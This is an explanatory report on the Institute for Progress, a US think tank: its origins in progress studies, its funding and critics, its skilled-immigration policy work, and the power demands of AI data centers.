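# The Institute for Progress and US policy on AI chips, skilled immigration, data centers and AI security

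## What the Institute for Progress is and where it came from

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on US science, technology and industrial policy. Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney, two policy analysts with degrees in economics, launched it in January 2022. IFP did not initially work on artificial intelligence (AI), but by 2026 it was publishing on the American lead over China in AI, fees for the visas that bring in foreign engineers, federal construction permits and AI systems that do AI research. It wants the US government to let companies build and hire faster, but also to tightly limit exports of advanced AI chips and better protect AI models against theft. This combination differs from the positions of both groups that put AI safety first and groups that mainly want less regulation.

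### Progress studies

The ideas behind IFP go back to "We Need a New Science of Progress", an essay that Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published in The Atlantic in July 2019. By progress they meant the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advance that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen posted the core of the argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They argued that many scholars study parts of the subject but work in separate fields and seldom confront the practical questions. Their example was the selection and training of gifted students. Psychometricians know which tests predict success, sociologists know how networks find talent, and economists have examined which communities produce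 innovators, but they do not necessarily attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals.

Collison and Cowen proposed a dedicated field, "progress studies", that would try to speed up progress as well as explain it. Policy was part of the plan from the beginning. In their essay, quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019), they wrote that the field would "attempt to concoct policies and prescriptions" for more useful progress.

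Many academics took offence. The economist Diane Coyle (2019) wrote of "a flurry of righteous indignation", but granted that many crucial questions about economic progress remained open. In her article, which Daily Maverick also ran, she noted that economists were already studying why technology clusters form where they do, why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did and why some organizations are so much more productive than others. Cowen answered that the essay discussed its antecedents in at least nine paragraphs. This rebuts the charge of ignorance, but doesn't show whether a new discipline would add anything to the economics of innovation. IFP didn't need to resolve that question, because it could recruit established economists from the existing discipline. Its senior fellows include Pierre Azoulay of MIT, Benjamin Jones of Northwestern and Chad Jones of Stanford, according to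 the Institute for Progress' *Team* page.

A small movement grew up around the essay. Collison keeps a list of responses to it, including the new online magazine Works in Progress and a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy, who later became an IFP fellow. Groups with different aims followed. According to Reason, the Roots of Progress concentrates on a philosophy of progress and on promoting young writers who share it. IFP focused on federal policy. This brought it close to the "abundance" movement, which wants more housing, energy and other goods and blames needless rules for their scarcity. Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, describe abundance as more explicitly political and progress studies as more concerned with the underlying work in science, innovation and entrepreneurship.

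### The launch essay

IFP opened on January 20, 2022 with a manifesto, *Progress Is a Policy Choice*. It notes that US productivity growth has been in long-term decline since the 1970s, scientific progress has slowed, and New York pays up to 15 times as much per kilometer of subway as other cities do. Yet new vaccines, enhanced geothermal power and cheap rocket launches suggest that much more is possible. Stapp and Watney attribute this gap to American institutions. They argue that over fifty years the country added veto points at nearly every level of government, failed to invest in the government's capacity to act, and became so polarized that each dispute carried higher stakes. Because they see the slowdown as the result of such choices, they think different choices could speed progress up.

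The essay treats policy as both an obstacle and a tool. It criticizes federal rules for treating geothermal drilling on public land more strictly than oil and gas drilling, and regulators for being slow to approve tests and treatments during the pandemic. But it also calls for the government to do more. Government can "push" a technology by paying for research up front, or "pull" it by offering a reward for the result. One form of pull is the advance market commitment, in which a government promises to buy a product, such as a vaccine, if someone develops it.

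The essay does not estimate how much of the slowdown is due to policy. It offers long-run trends and telling examples, and it observes that discoveries now seem less fundamental even as spending on them rises, which could also be because new ideas have become harder to find. The evidence supports a more modest claim than the title, that slow progress is partly a policy choice and that this part is worth working on.

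A later passage matters more for AI, though it hardly mentions AI. Stapp and Watney write that technology is path-dependent, meaning that early choices constrain later ones, so it matters where a new technology first takes shape. They want that place to be the United States because it is large, attracts immigrants and is a liberal democracy, and they find no other country with all three qualities. They also argue that leading technology companies and laboratories should stay in countries where liberal democratic values will shape their work. IFP therefore cared about which country leads, as well as how fast the world progresses, before it wrote about chip exports at any length. Caring about who leads gives a reason to keep chips from China that an interest in worldwide progress alone would not obviously provide.

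### Five areas and a test for choosing issues

The launch essay named three areas of work: metascience (the study of how science works and, here, of how government funds it), high-skilled immigration, and biosecurity, which covers defence against pandemics. IFP later widened biosecurity to biotechnology and added infrastructure and emerging technology. AI falls under several of these areas: chips and the security of models belong to emerging technology, power and permits to infrastructure, and the supply of researchers to immigration. The two added areas had the most staff on a version of the team page from before Watney's departure in 2026, which lists five people on emerging technology, four on infrastructure, three on immigration, two on metascience and one on biotechnology.

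Within these areas, IFP picks issues using a test it credits to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. An issue should be important, meaning that success would matter; tractable, meaning that progress is possible now; and neglected, meaning that few others are working on it. The test steers IFP away from the largest public fights. On its team page, IFP gives the example of immigration, comparing comprehensive reform in Congress with clearer executive rules for little-used visas. Comprehensive reform is more important, but many groups already work on it and it has failed repeatedly, whereas a small staff might be able to get the rules clarified.

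The Institute for Progress therefore prefers executive action, which needs no new law. Congress writes broad mandates, and federal agencies then make thousands of significant decisions each year about regulations, spending and research. According to the launch essay, these decisions affect the country as much as any law does but get far less publicity, and a think tank can help by refining ideas, giving agencies technical assistance as they carry them out, and bringing in outside parties. The institute still favored this approach in October 2026, when it released a report on how "existing federal authorities" could double the American lead over China in AI by the end of 2027. It also works on legislation, and another report that month explained a permitting bill before Congress. The launch essay does not discuss a drawback of executive action, which is that a later administration can undo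 it, also without a vote.

IFP also likes to work quietly with Congress. The launch essay borrows the idea of a "Secret Congress" from the writers Simon Bazelon and Matt Yglesias, who observed that bills often pass because the news media ignore them and neither party has made them a cause. Stapp and Watney cite the ban on surprise medical bills and $35 billion for clean energy research, both from Donald Trump's first term. They also argue from expected value, the size of a result multiplied by its probability, that even a small chance of changing a trillion-dollar spending bill can justify a good deal of work.

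### The basic terms of its AI work

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on enormous amounts of text or other data. Each use of the finished model also takes compute. AI chips, many of them from the US company Nvidia, supply this power by doing very large numbers of simple calculations at once, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights can run it without paying for the training, which is why IFP treats the theft of weights as a matter of national security.

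US export controls forbid the sale of listed technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a customer in China must apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS can change which chips the rules cover without a new act of Congress, so the subject suits a think tank that looks for powers the executive branch already holds.

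Construction can also fall under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to review environmental effects before they approve or fund a project. The law sets a procedure but doesn't require a particular result. Freethink's *A playbook for the next century of progress* cites a comparison by Stapp and his IFP colleague Brian Potter of NEPA with rules such as a limit on the carbon monoxide that a car may emit. The car rule requires an outcome, whereas an agency can satisfy NEPA and still approve a harmful project, or spend years reviewing a harmless one. A data center on private land may never trigger NEPA, but a project that needs federal land, money or permits can.

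The H-1B is the main US temporary work visa for skilled workers, and for most employers the law caps the number issued each year. The launch essay objected that the visa ties an immigrant to a specific company. Business groups asked for more H-1B visas, but Stapp and Watney preferred more flexible routes, such as the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability. IFP's early visa work followed that preference.

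### Founders, board and fellows

Watney came to IFP from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank of moderate Democrats, where he directed innovation policy and covered AI. Before that, according to the Federation of American Scientists biography *Caleb Watney*, he worked at the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, and at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. Stapp had worked at both Mercatus and the Progressive Policy Institute. The two founders therefore had contacts in both parties before starting IFP, which a strategy of quiet bipartisan work requires.

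The board's outside members extend the same network. Zachary Graves comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center technology think tank, and Dan Correa from the Federation of American Scientists, an old science-policy organization. Tamara Winter works at Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Collison's company. IFP had a joint project with the federation from its first month. The federation's *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022) describes how 18 contributors spent seven weeks drafting policy memos and revising them with advice from veteran policymakers.

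None of the three outside directors comes from an organization devoted to AI safety. The field is represented among the non-resident senior fellows, who advise the staff and collaborate on projects. One of them is Miles Brundage, an independent researcher who previously worked on policy at OpenAI. Other fellows come from biosecurity, and Nicholas Bagley of the University of Michigan studies administrative law, the rules that govern how agencies act. These affiliations show whom IFP consults and who is willing to be publicly associated with it, but not who decides what it will argue.

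### Money

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that distributes much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported IFP before it had published anything. The grant record, Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*, shows $2,215,000 over a year and a half, with an award date of October 2021. The sum seems to have grown, since EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* gave it as $1.6 million in July 2022 and Open Philanthropy updated its figure that September. The forum's entry also lists $480,000 from the Future Fund, a charitable fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. IFP received further gifts of unstated size from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, from Patrick Collison and his brother John, and from Emergent Ventures, a grant program that Cowen runs at Mercatus. Cowen mentioned the Emergent Ventures support when he recommended the new think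 tank in Marginal Revolution's *Institute for Progress*. Patrick Collison and Cowen, who wrote the 2019 essay, therefore both helped finance IFP.

A much larger commitment followed in March 2023. *Institute for Progress*, a record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists it as $7.8 million over three years. Open Philanthropy later reported three general support grants totaling $9,341,660, also over three years. Spread evenly, that total is about $3.1 million a year, almost exactly what IFP spent in 2023 according to Cause IQ's *Institute for Progress*, which draws on tax filings. One funder could therefore have covered all of IFP's spending that year. IFP had 14 employees by then and took in $8.2 million.

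The other known grants are much smaller. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave $249,000 in 2023 to connect federal agencies with researchers who study science, according to Granted's *Institute For Progress*. IFP also names Arnold Ventures and the Smith Richardson Foundation as supporters. It says it accepts no donations from corporations or foreign governments, and that the vast majority of its support is not tied to particular projects. Unrestricted money lets staff choose their topics, but a think tank that depends on one donor to renew its funding has reason to consider that donor's priorities.

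IFP's early ties to effective altruism went beyond money. In its first tax return, which Siviq reproduces, IFP gave its legal name as "Institute for Progress and Altruism" and said that it brings the best ideas of the progress studies and effective altruism communities to policymakers in Washington. Stapp signed the return in February 2023, three months after FTX collapsed and badly damaged effective altruism's reputation. The later mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Institute for Progress* mentions only innovation policy and neither community.

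Staff have since moved between IFP and its main funder. In July 2026 Watney left to become managing director of public policy at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His role covers US AI policy, government relations and the Abundance and Growth Fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Clancy, the former IFP fellow, directs that fund, and Patrick Collison has contributed to it. Stapp remains IFP's chief executive, and Tim Fist, who had led its emerging technology work, is now its president.

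### Criticism of the funders

The American Prospect, a progressive magazine, published the most direct attack on these connections in November 2024. Writers from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argued that the abundance agenda repackages deregulation for a time when free-market economics has lost favor, and that it gives effective altruists a new cause to identify with after the FTX fraud. They wrote that IFP has "a bevy of corporate ties". As evidence they cited $110,000 that IFP received from the Foundation for American Innovation in 2022, Graves's seat on the board, the founders' years at Mercatus, and a grant from the investor Peter Thiel that had launched Emergent Ventures. They also cited Open Philanthropy, Collison, Bankman-Fried and Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

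The facts about IFP's funding are mostly public, but they do not quite amount to corporate funding. Each gift on the list came from a nonprofit or a wealthy individual, which is consistent with IFP's stated refusal of company donations. The description of IFP as "extremely pro-crypto" has less support, since it rests on remarks by the two founders and cryptocurrency is not among IFP's five areas. The article's point about Anthropic is more relevant to AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Rules on chips and model security affect Anthropic and its rivals, and a ban on corporate donations does not address that kind of indirect interest. The article does not show that any IFP position changed to suit a donor.

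In 2025 critics on the right made a related complaint about chips, though against another organization. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* looked at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government and is also funded by Open Philanthropy. The newspaper noted that many effective altruists favor export controls because they fear what AI could do without careful management. Horizon replied that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that its fellows hold a range of views. IFP could not give that answer, because it does take policy positions, but it can defend them with published reasoning that others can check, including the calculations behind its case on chips.

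Revolving Door Project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025) announced a longer report on the movement's funders and objected to center-left advocates sharing a stage with groups funded by technology and oil money. IFP's supporters would call such a broad coalition bipartisan. Stapp and Watney said at the outset that they would work with sympathetic policymakers of either party.

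### Four grades of evidence for influence

IFP says it aims for "counterfactual policy impact", meaning policy changes that would not have happened without it, and tries not to measure success by the number of papers it publishes. Nobody can observe that impact directly, and IFP's preference for quiet work leaves fewer traces than a public campaign would. Coefficient Giving praises IFP's record in the same words, but it funded much of that work and was announcing that it had hired one of IFP's founders. Better evidence has to come from the policies themselves and the officials who made them, and it falls into four grades, from strong to weak.

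The best evidence of IFP's influence is a citation of IFP or one of its papers by officials in a rule, an order, a hearing or a public statement. A citation proves that the work reached decision-makers, but it can mislead because officials sometimes cite a paper to support a decision they had already made.

The next kind of evidence is matching text, where an official document repeats distinctive features of a proposal IFP published earlier, such as an unusual mechanism, a particular threshold or an obscure legal power. The rarer the shared detail, the more strongly it suggests that IFP influenced the document. Broad similarity is weak evidence, and even a close match may mean that IFP and the government drew on the same earlier source.

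Personal involvement is weaker evidence of influence. When IFP staff advise an agency or leave to join one, this shows that they had access, but not which ideas the agency took from them. One example is IFP's partnership with the National Science Foundation, which began in 2023 to test new ways of funding risky research. Berger and Reid, who write as founding donors, present it as a policy win, and it does show that IFP worked directly with an agency. In the Horizon case, Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. The Washington Examiner asked his office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill and got no response, so the only evidence of a connection is the timing.

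The weakest grade is mere agreement, when the government does something IFP had recommended and nothing else links the two. Companies, other think tanks and officials themselves often want the same change, especially on a popular cause such as faster permitting. But if a rule closely follows an IFP design and a former IFP fellow was in the responsible office when officials drafted it, together these facts make influence much more likely than either would alone.

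## Skilled immigration through existing law, 2022 to 2024

The Institute for Progress (IFP) treats skilled people as an input to AI, like chips and electricity. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan in early 2025, IFP listed attracting "superstar AI talent" alongside better export controls. Training a research scientist takes years, so a country that needs more of them quickly has to recruit abroad. A researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco also adds to American capacity and reduces China's, which matters to IFP because it cares where new technologies are developed.

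The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) offers evidence that demand for AI workers grew faster than supply. From 2015 to 2019, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, US employment of computer research scientists grew by 73% and their average pay by 27%, four times the national rate.

### Who does AI research and starts AI companies

The same paper relies heavily on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Foreign nationals earned more than half of US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from 2015 through 2017. Of those who graduated in computer science in 2017, 87% intended to stay. In a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates, a third of those who had left the country called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. Lawfare cites an estimate that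 about 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States, though this does not show how many of them need an American visa.

The evidence on founders comes from three studies of the AI 50, Forbes magazine's list of promising AI startups. CSET's *Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* used public records of birthplace and education for the 125 founders on the 2019 list, and found that 33 of the 50 companies (66%) had at least one immigrant founder. The National Foundation for American Policy (2023), which relied partly on interviews, found the same was true of 28 of the 43 US companies (65%) on the 2023 list, according to Axios' *Immigrants play outsize role in the AI game* (2023). Institute for Progress' *Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025) put the count for 2025 at 25 of 42 (60%).

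These results agree well, but they use a generous measure that counts any company with at least one immigrant founder. In the CSET study, only 42% of individual founders were immigrants. The studies also do not estimate how many of these companies Americans would have started anyway. The more useful finding for visa policy is that 72% of the immigrant founders first came on student visas, so the country's main problem was keeping people it had already admitted.

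### The green-card exemption that failed

A green card gives permanent residence and frees its holder from dependence on one employer. Congress set the caps on employment-based green cards in 1990 and has barely changed them. Jeremy Neufeld, IFP's director of immigration policy, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that the government issues about 120,000 a year and that fewer than half go to the workers themselves, because spouses and children count against the same cap (Neufeld 2026, *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld*). He also cited research that each extra year of waiting cuts the share of new PhDs who stay by more than five percentage points. In an earlier paper, he put the backlog at over a million (Neufeld 2025).

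In February 2022 the House of Representatives passed the America COMPETES Act. Section 80303 would have exempted people with STEM doctorates or master's degrees from research-intensive universities, in the United States or abroad, from the worldwide cap and the per-country limits. They would still have needed an approved petition, and those with master's degrees would have needed an employer in a critical industry. The American Action Forum's *America COMPETES Act and DoD's Cybersecurity Workforce Demands* pointed out that defense jobs typically require permanent residence, so the exemption would also have given the Pentagon more people to hire.

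The Senate did not take up the provision, and negotiators dropped it from the bill that became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. The act subsidized chip factories but added no green cards for the engineers who might work in them. That summer Representative Zoe Lofgren tried to attach a narrower version, limited to people with doctorates, to the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee blocked a vote on it because it was not budget-neutral.

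IFP was only weeks old when the House acted, so it can hardly have shaped the text. It later worked on the budget problem. Matthew Esche, an IFP fellow, and colleagues modeled 16 ways extra green cards change the population, for example by freeing up temporary visas that other people then use. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used their work to estimate the cost of such an exemption.

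### Two rounds of executive action

The Biden administration had begun using its existing powers before the bill failed. On January 21, 2022, it announced new guidance on visas and green cards for scientists, a longer list of fields in which foreign graduates could work for up to three years after their degree, and a program to place visiting researchers in companies. The American Institute of Physics judged the changes minor compared with what Congress could do.

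Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security and the Labor Department to clarify and modernize the immigration routes open to AI experts, as Law360's *How AI Executive Order Aims To Compete For Foreign Talent* explains. It also directed the Labor Department to ask the public about shortage occupations, and the State Department to consider new criteria for the list used to require some exchange visitors to return home. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the revocation did not by itself cancel what agencies had already finished under it.

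### Extraordinary ability: the O-1A and the EB-1

The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual cap or lottery, but the standard is very high. An applicant must have won a major prize or meet three of eight criteria, such as awards and scholarly articles. For three decades the government offered scientists no guidance on these criteria. The January 2022 guidance explained all eight and gave examples of how someone with a STEM doctorate might qualify. Use of the visa in STEM fields then rose by 33% in two years.

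IFP wanted this kind of change but did not cause it. The guidance came out one day after IFP's public launch. Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer who joined the White House science office in June 2021, had put the O-1A on her list of projects from the start. She says in Statecraft's *How to Reform High-Skilled Immigration* that the policies she worked on "probably wouldn't have happened if I wasn't there". Nice later became IFP's immigration counsel, which gave IFP expertise and contacts but is not evidence that IFP influenced the 2022 decision.

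IFP then tried to get more people to use the O-1A visa. It published a guide for researchers in defense-related fields and in June 2024 joined a letter asking for further changes to the guidance. In 2025 it proposed letting visa holders' spouses work. It also wanted the government to state plainly that applicants may hope to settle permanently, because consular officers had turned away startup founders who could not prove they planned to leave.

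The EB-1 green card has a similar category for people who have risen to the very top of their field, and applicants don't need an employer to sponsor them. The 2023 order covered this category along with the O-1A, but none of IFP's 11 recommendations in 2025 is specific to it, so there is little IFP influence to grade.

### National interest waivers

The EB-2 green card is for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. Normally an employer must offer the applicant a job and obtain a labor certification, which involves testing whether qualified American workers are available. The government can waive both requirements "in the national interest", which lets applicants petition without an employer. They must show that their work matters to the nation, that they are well placed to advance it, and that the country would benefit even without the usual labor test.

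The law dates from 1990, but it was unclear how scientists could qualify. According to the Institute for Progress's *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process*, most experienced lawyers prepared waiver petitions as if they were EB-1 petitions, with extensive evidence that the applicant was already prominent. The 2022 guidance distinguished the two categories and gave weight to advanced degrees in fields the White House lists as critical, including AI. From January 2023, applicants could also pay for a decision within 45 business days instead of waiting 10 to 12 months.

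Figures from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides these petitions, show a large shift between the last fiscal year before the pandemic and the first full year after the guidance.

| STEM petitions for the EB-2 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All petitions filed | 59,100 | 53,960 |
| Waiver petitions filed | 9,260 | 20,950 |
| All petitions approved | 59,950 | 57,150 |
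| Waiver petitions approved | 5,600 | 21,240 |
| Waiver petitions denied | 320 | 2,120 |

Waiver approvals almost quadrupled while total approvals fell slightly, so the guidance seems to have changed how scientists applied more than how many were approved. The guidance did not cause all of the shift, because labor certification had also become much slower, as the law firm Clark Hill's *USCIS Policy Manual Update and Recent Trends in EB-2 National Interest Waiver* (2025) noted. Denials rose from about 5% of decided waiver cases to 9%, a modest increase given how many more people applied. An approved petition only secures a place in line for a capped green card.

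IFP explained the 2022 text but deserves no credit for the text itself, for the same reason as with the O-1A. Two lawyers who wrote with IFP filed a batch of short petitions for people with STEM doctorates and won every case without a request for more evidence. They had no comparison group, but the result gave other lawyers a method to copy.

The waiver and the O-1A are both based on statute, so a president can't abolish them, but officials can rewrite the guidance or apply it more strictly. In February 2025, the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported that some advocates feared Trump's new AI order would lead to fewer approvals for AI workers. A collection of letters and guides from the Institute for Progress (2024), last updated in August 2026, still includes advice on both routes, so IFP evidently thinks they are worth using, though this doesn't show current approval rates.

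### Schedule A

Since 1965 the Labor Department has had to certify that hiring a foreign worker for a green-card job will not displace Americans or worsen their pay. Checking every job separately was slow, so the department drew up Schedule A, a list of occupations it certifies in advance so that employers can skip the individual certification. The early lists included engineers and physicists. Since 1991 the list has covered only nurses, physical therapists and a rarely used category for people with exceptional ability in the sciences or arts.

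IFP wanted the Labor Department to use a formula to add occupations to Schedule A. It joined a letter to the acting labor secretary in June 2023, four months before Biden's order, and then released its Help Wanted Index, which ranks occupations by signs of shortage. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Reviving Schedule A* describes the method as close to the one Britain used for its own shortage list. The department issued its request for information 52 days after the order and received 2,036 comments. IFP found that 151 of them gave substantive arguments or sources. Of those, 53% supported an update and 47% opposed it.

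No new rule followed, so Trump had none to keep or repeal, and in March 2025 IFP was again asking the government to put AI occupations on the list. The order did what IFP and its co-signers had requested, but a congressional committee and the National Academies of Sciences also supported an update. The order therefore counts only as agreement, the weakest grade of evidence that IFP influenced policy. IFP certainly shaped the debate outside government, since the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor unions, criticized IFP's online tool by name in its comment.

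### The J-1 skills list

The J-1 visa is for exchange visitors, from au pairs to professors. Some of them must spend two years in their home country before they can get a green card or certain work visas, for example because the State Department has listed their skills as ones their country clearly needs. The department first published this list in 1972, when most economists thought that skilled emigration hurt poor countries. It had last revised the list in 2009. The list covered all engineers from China, so the United States was sending some of them back after giving them research experience.

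In August 2024 IFP published the first estimate of how many skilled visitors the list affected, 35,000 to 44,000 a year over the previous decade. It also tested a replacement by economists Michael Clemens and William Kerr, which would assign fields based on each country's income and then adjust for small size, high emigration and other factors. Their version would have cut the number affected by about 90%.

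The State Department published a new list that December. Its *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024) keeps a country on the list if its income per person, adjusted for local prices, is below $7,500. A country between $7,500 and $15,000 stays on if it is small or has lost many people to emigration. By IFP's count, 37 countries dropped off and 45 remained. China, India and South Korea were among those removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exchange Visa Skills List Updated with Eye on Foreign Talent*. The removals also applied to people who had come under the older lists.

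This is IFP's best case for influence in the period, because both designs use income, size and emigration. But the department did not change the listed skills, whereas Clemens and Kerr would have narrowed them sharply. The timing also weakens the case, because the department sent its rule for White House review in March 2024, five months before IFP's paper. The department's own economists helped design the criteria and could have chosen such common measures themselves. Others were also lobbying, including the immigration law firm Fragomen (2024), and the notice does not cite IFP.

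The department plans to review the list every three years, so the next review is due in late 2027. In July 2026 it proposed stricter deadlines for extending J-1 programs, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department proposed rule exchange visitor program termination extension and reinstatement* (2026). That proposal does not address which countries are on the list.

### Wages

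Labor unions and groups that favor lower immigration worry that easier visas let employers fill jobs without raising pay. Writing for the Center for Immigration Studies, Jacobs (2024) objected in *DOL Is Considering Allowing More Employers to Circumvent Protections for American Workers* that expanding Schedule A would let STEM employers hire foreigners without first trying to hire Americans. The center also noted that the Labor Department had conceded its data "are not sufficient" to show a shortage. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, said that low unemployment among STEM graduates may only mean that they found work in other fields. The Economic Policy Institute argued that government data are out of date and that IFP's list changes with the assumptions behind it.

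IFP accepted part of this criticism. It agreed that any test should center on wage growth, since a real shortage should push pay up, and that job vacancies are a poor guide because they may reflect bad offers. To check whether its list was stable, IFP set the tool's 11 parameters at random 1,000 times. Electrical engineers, surgeons and physicists made the list in at least two-thirds of the runs, while 88% of occupations made it in fewer than half. IFP replied to the complaint about old data that green cards suit lasting shortages, which can still be identified from older data.

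These replies show that a formula could find occupations where pay is rising unusually fast, but not that admitting more workers would leave pay there unchanged. If a shortage is raising wages, relieving it should slow the rise, at least for a while. IFP's stronger argument is that skilled immigrants also create work for others. In his testimony, Neufeld credited them with 32% of American innovation since 1976, although they are about 16% of the population. That benefits the whole economy, but an engineer who competes directly with the newcomers may still be worse off. The objection is weaker against the waiver, even though it also skips the labor test, because its holders can leave an employer who underpays them. The objection is stronger against the H-1B, whose selection and wage rules IFP itself later pressed to change.

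### Openness and research security

The security objection is harder for IFP to answer because IFP accepts its premise. Neufeld told Congress that China had recruited researchers through its Thousand Talents Plan, that US officials had identified espionage concerns and arrested participants, and that Beijing then reorganized the program under another name. IFP also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and protect model weights from theft, so it has to explain why it would let more Chinese researchers stay.

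IFP's main answer is that sending foreign scientists away also harms security. Neufeld gives the example of Erdal Arikan, a Turkish scientist trained at Caltech and MIT who could not get a green card and went home, where he did work that became the basis of China's lead in 5G. This is a single case, and Chinese companies might have used his published ideas wherever he lived. Better evidence comes from a 2022 IFP analysis, reported in AAU's *New Report Says U.S. Needs to Step Up in Global Competition*, which found that 56% of people with STEM doctorates in defense-related industries were foreign-born. Excluding foreign scientists would therefore weaken the work that security rules are supposed to protect.

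IFP's proposals also vary with security risk. It supports conditional green cards for vetted researchers from allied countries and members of the Quad, a group that includes India but not China. It has proposed an office that would work with the intelligence agencies to find and vet top foreign scientists, and could offer them 80 green cards a year. Its 2025 paper suggested that the Pentagon identify people worth recruiting from Chinese AI labs. IFP also asked for clearer guidance on the "deemed exports" rule, not its removal. Under this export control, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it.

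IFP's aim of keeping scarce chips out of China is compatible in principle with its aim of attracting skilled people from there. But those people can take knowledge back with them, and the ordinary immigration routes, including the waiver and the revised J-1 list, lack the special vetting that IFP proposes for its allied program. Arrests are a poor measure of this risk because successful theft may never be discovered. Visa officers also cannot tell which engineers will later copy a model's weights, so a more open visa policy makes security inside the laboratory more important.

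## Why electric power limits data centers, June 2024 to January 2025

In June 2024 IFP began publishing *Compute in America* (2024), a three-part series on AI data centers. IFP wanted companies to build these data centers in the United States, power them with new energy technologies and protect the models inside from theft. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on how data centers work. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second, which came out that October. They discussed how large the sites will become and argued that a shortage of electricity was the main thing that could push them abroad.

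### What an AI data center contains

As Potter explains in *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), a large data center holds tens of thousands of computers in racks, tall frames that also carry network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. Such a center can draw 100 megawatts, about as much as 75,000 homes. All of that power becomes heat, and removing that heat takes at least 12 million cubic feet of air a minute.

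AI chips use more power than other chips in the same space. A typical rack uses 5 to 10 kilowatts, but a rack of Nvidia's H100 chips can use more than 40, and one of Nvidia's newer systems uses 120. Air cooling becomes inadequate somewhere between 20 and 50 kilowatts per rack, so the newest designs pipe liquid around the chips. Many older data centers therefore can't simply swap in AI hardware, and Meta canceled several data center projects so it could redesign them for AI.

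Skeptics replied that efficiency gains had always offset the growth in demand. US data centers doubled their energy use between 2000 and 2007, then held it flat for a decade while internet traffic grew rapidly. Potter accepts this history but doubts that it will repeat. In 2007 an average large data center used 1.5 watts for cooling and other overhead for every watt of computing, whereas the best now use about 0.1, which leaves little overhead to cut. The computation behind leading AI models was also growing four to seven times a year, while internet traffic had taken about ten years to grow twentyfold. Potter still expects an outcome between the skeptics' view and the most extreme forecasts, in which data centers would soon use 20% of all electricity.

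### Training sites and sites that serve users

Fist and Datta's paper for the Institute for Progress distinguishes data centers that train AI models from those that serve users. In a training site, many thousands of chips work on one job and exchange data at regular intervals, so a delay in one part holds up the rest. Because the site doesn't need a fast connection to the public, a company can build it wherever it finds enough land and power. Serving users, called inference, takes only tens of chips at a time, and older chips are often good enough. But inference sites need to be near major fiber routes so that answers arrive quickly.

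The paper predicts that developers will split their compute about equally between training and serving. It cites research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, which found that using ten times more compute in training can cut the compute needed for serving by up to ten times. Suppose serving takes 99 units and training takes 1. After the trade, serving takes 9.9 and training takes 10, so the total falls from 100 to about 20. Developers would keep making such trades until neither side dominated. Fist and Datta raise the fallback of reserving scarce American power for training, but if training is half of the total, much of it might still have to go abroad.

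Both kinds of site need firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock. An interruption at a site that serves millions of customers can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. A training site has no customers waiting, but its chips are so expensive that the owner loses money whenever they are idle.

### From 30 megawatts to 5 gigawatts

OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on 25,000 chips that drew about 30 megawatts. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer for 2028 that could need 5,000 megawatts. That is about 170 times as much power, or roughly what 4 million American homes use.

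IFP's chip count is harder to reconcile with this. IFP expected the largest clusters of 2030 to have about a million chips and use 5 gigawatts, or 5 kilowatts per chip. GPT-4's cluster used 1.2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would run about 4 million chips, so the forecast assumes either chips that use much more power or several times as many chips.

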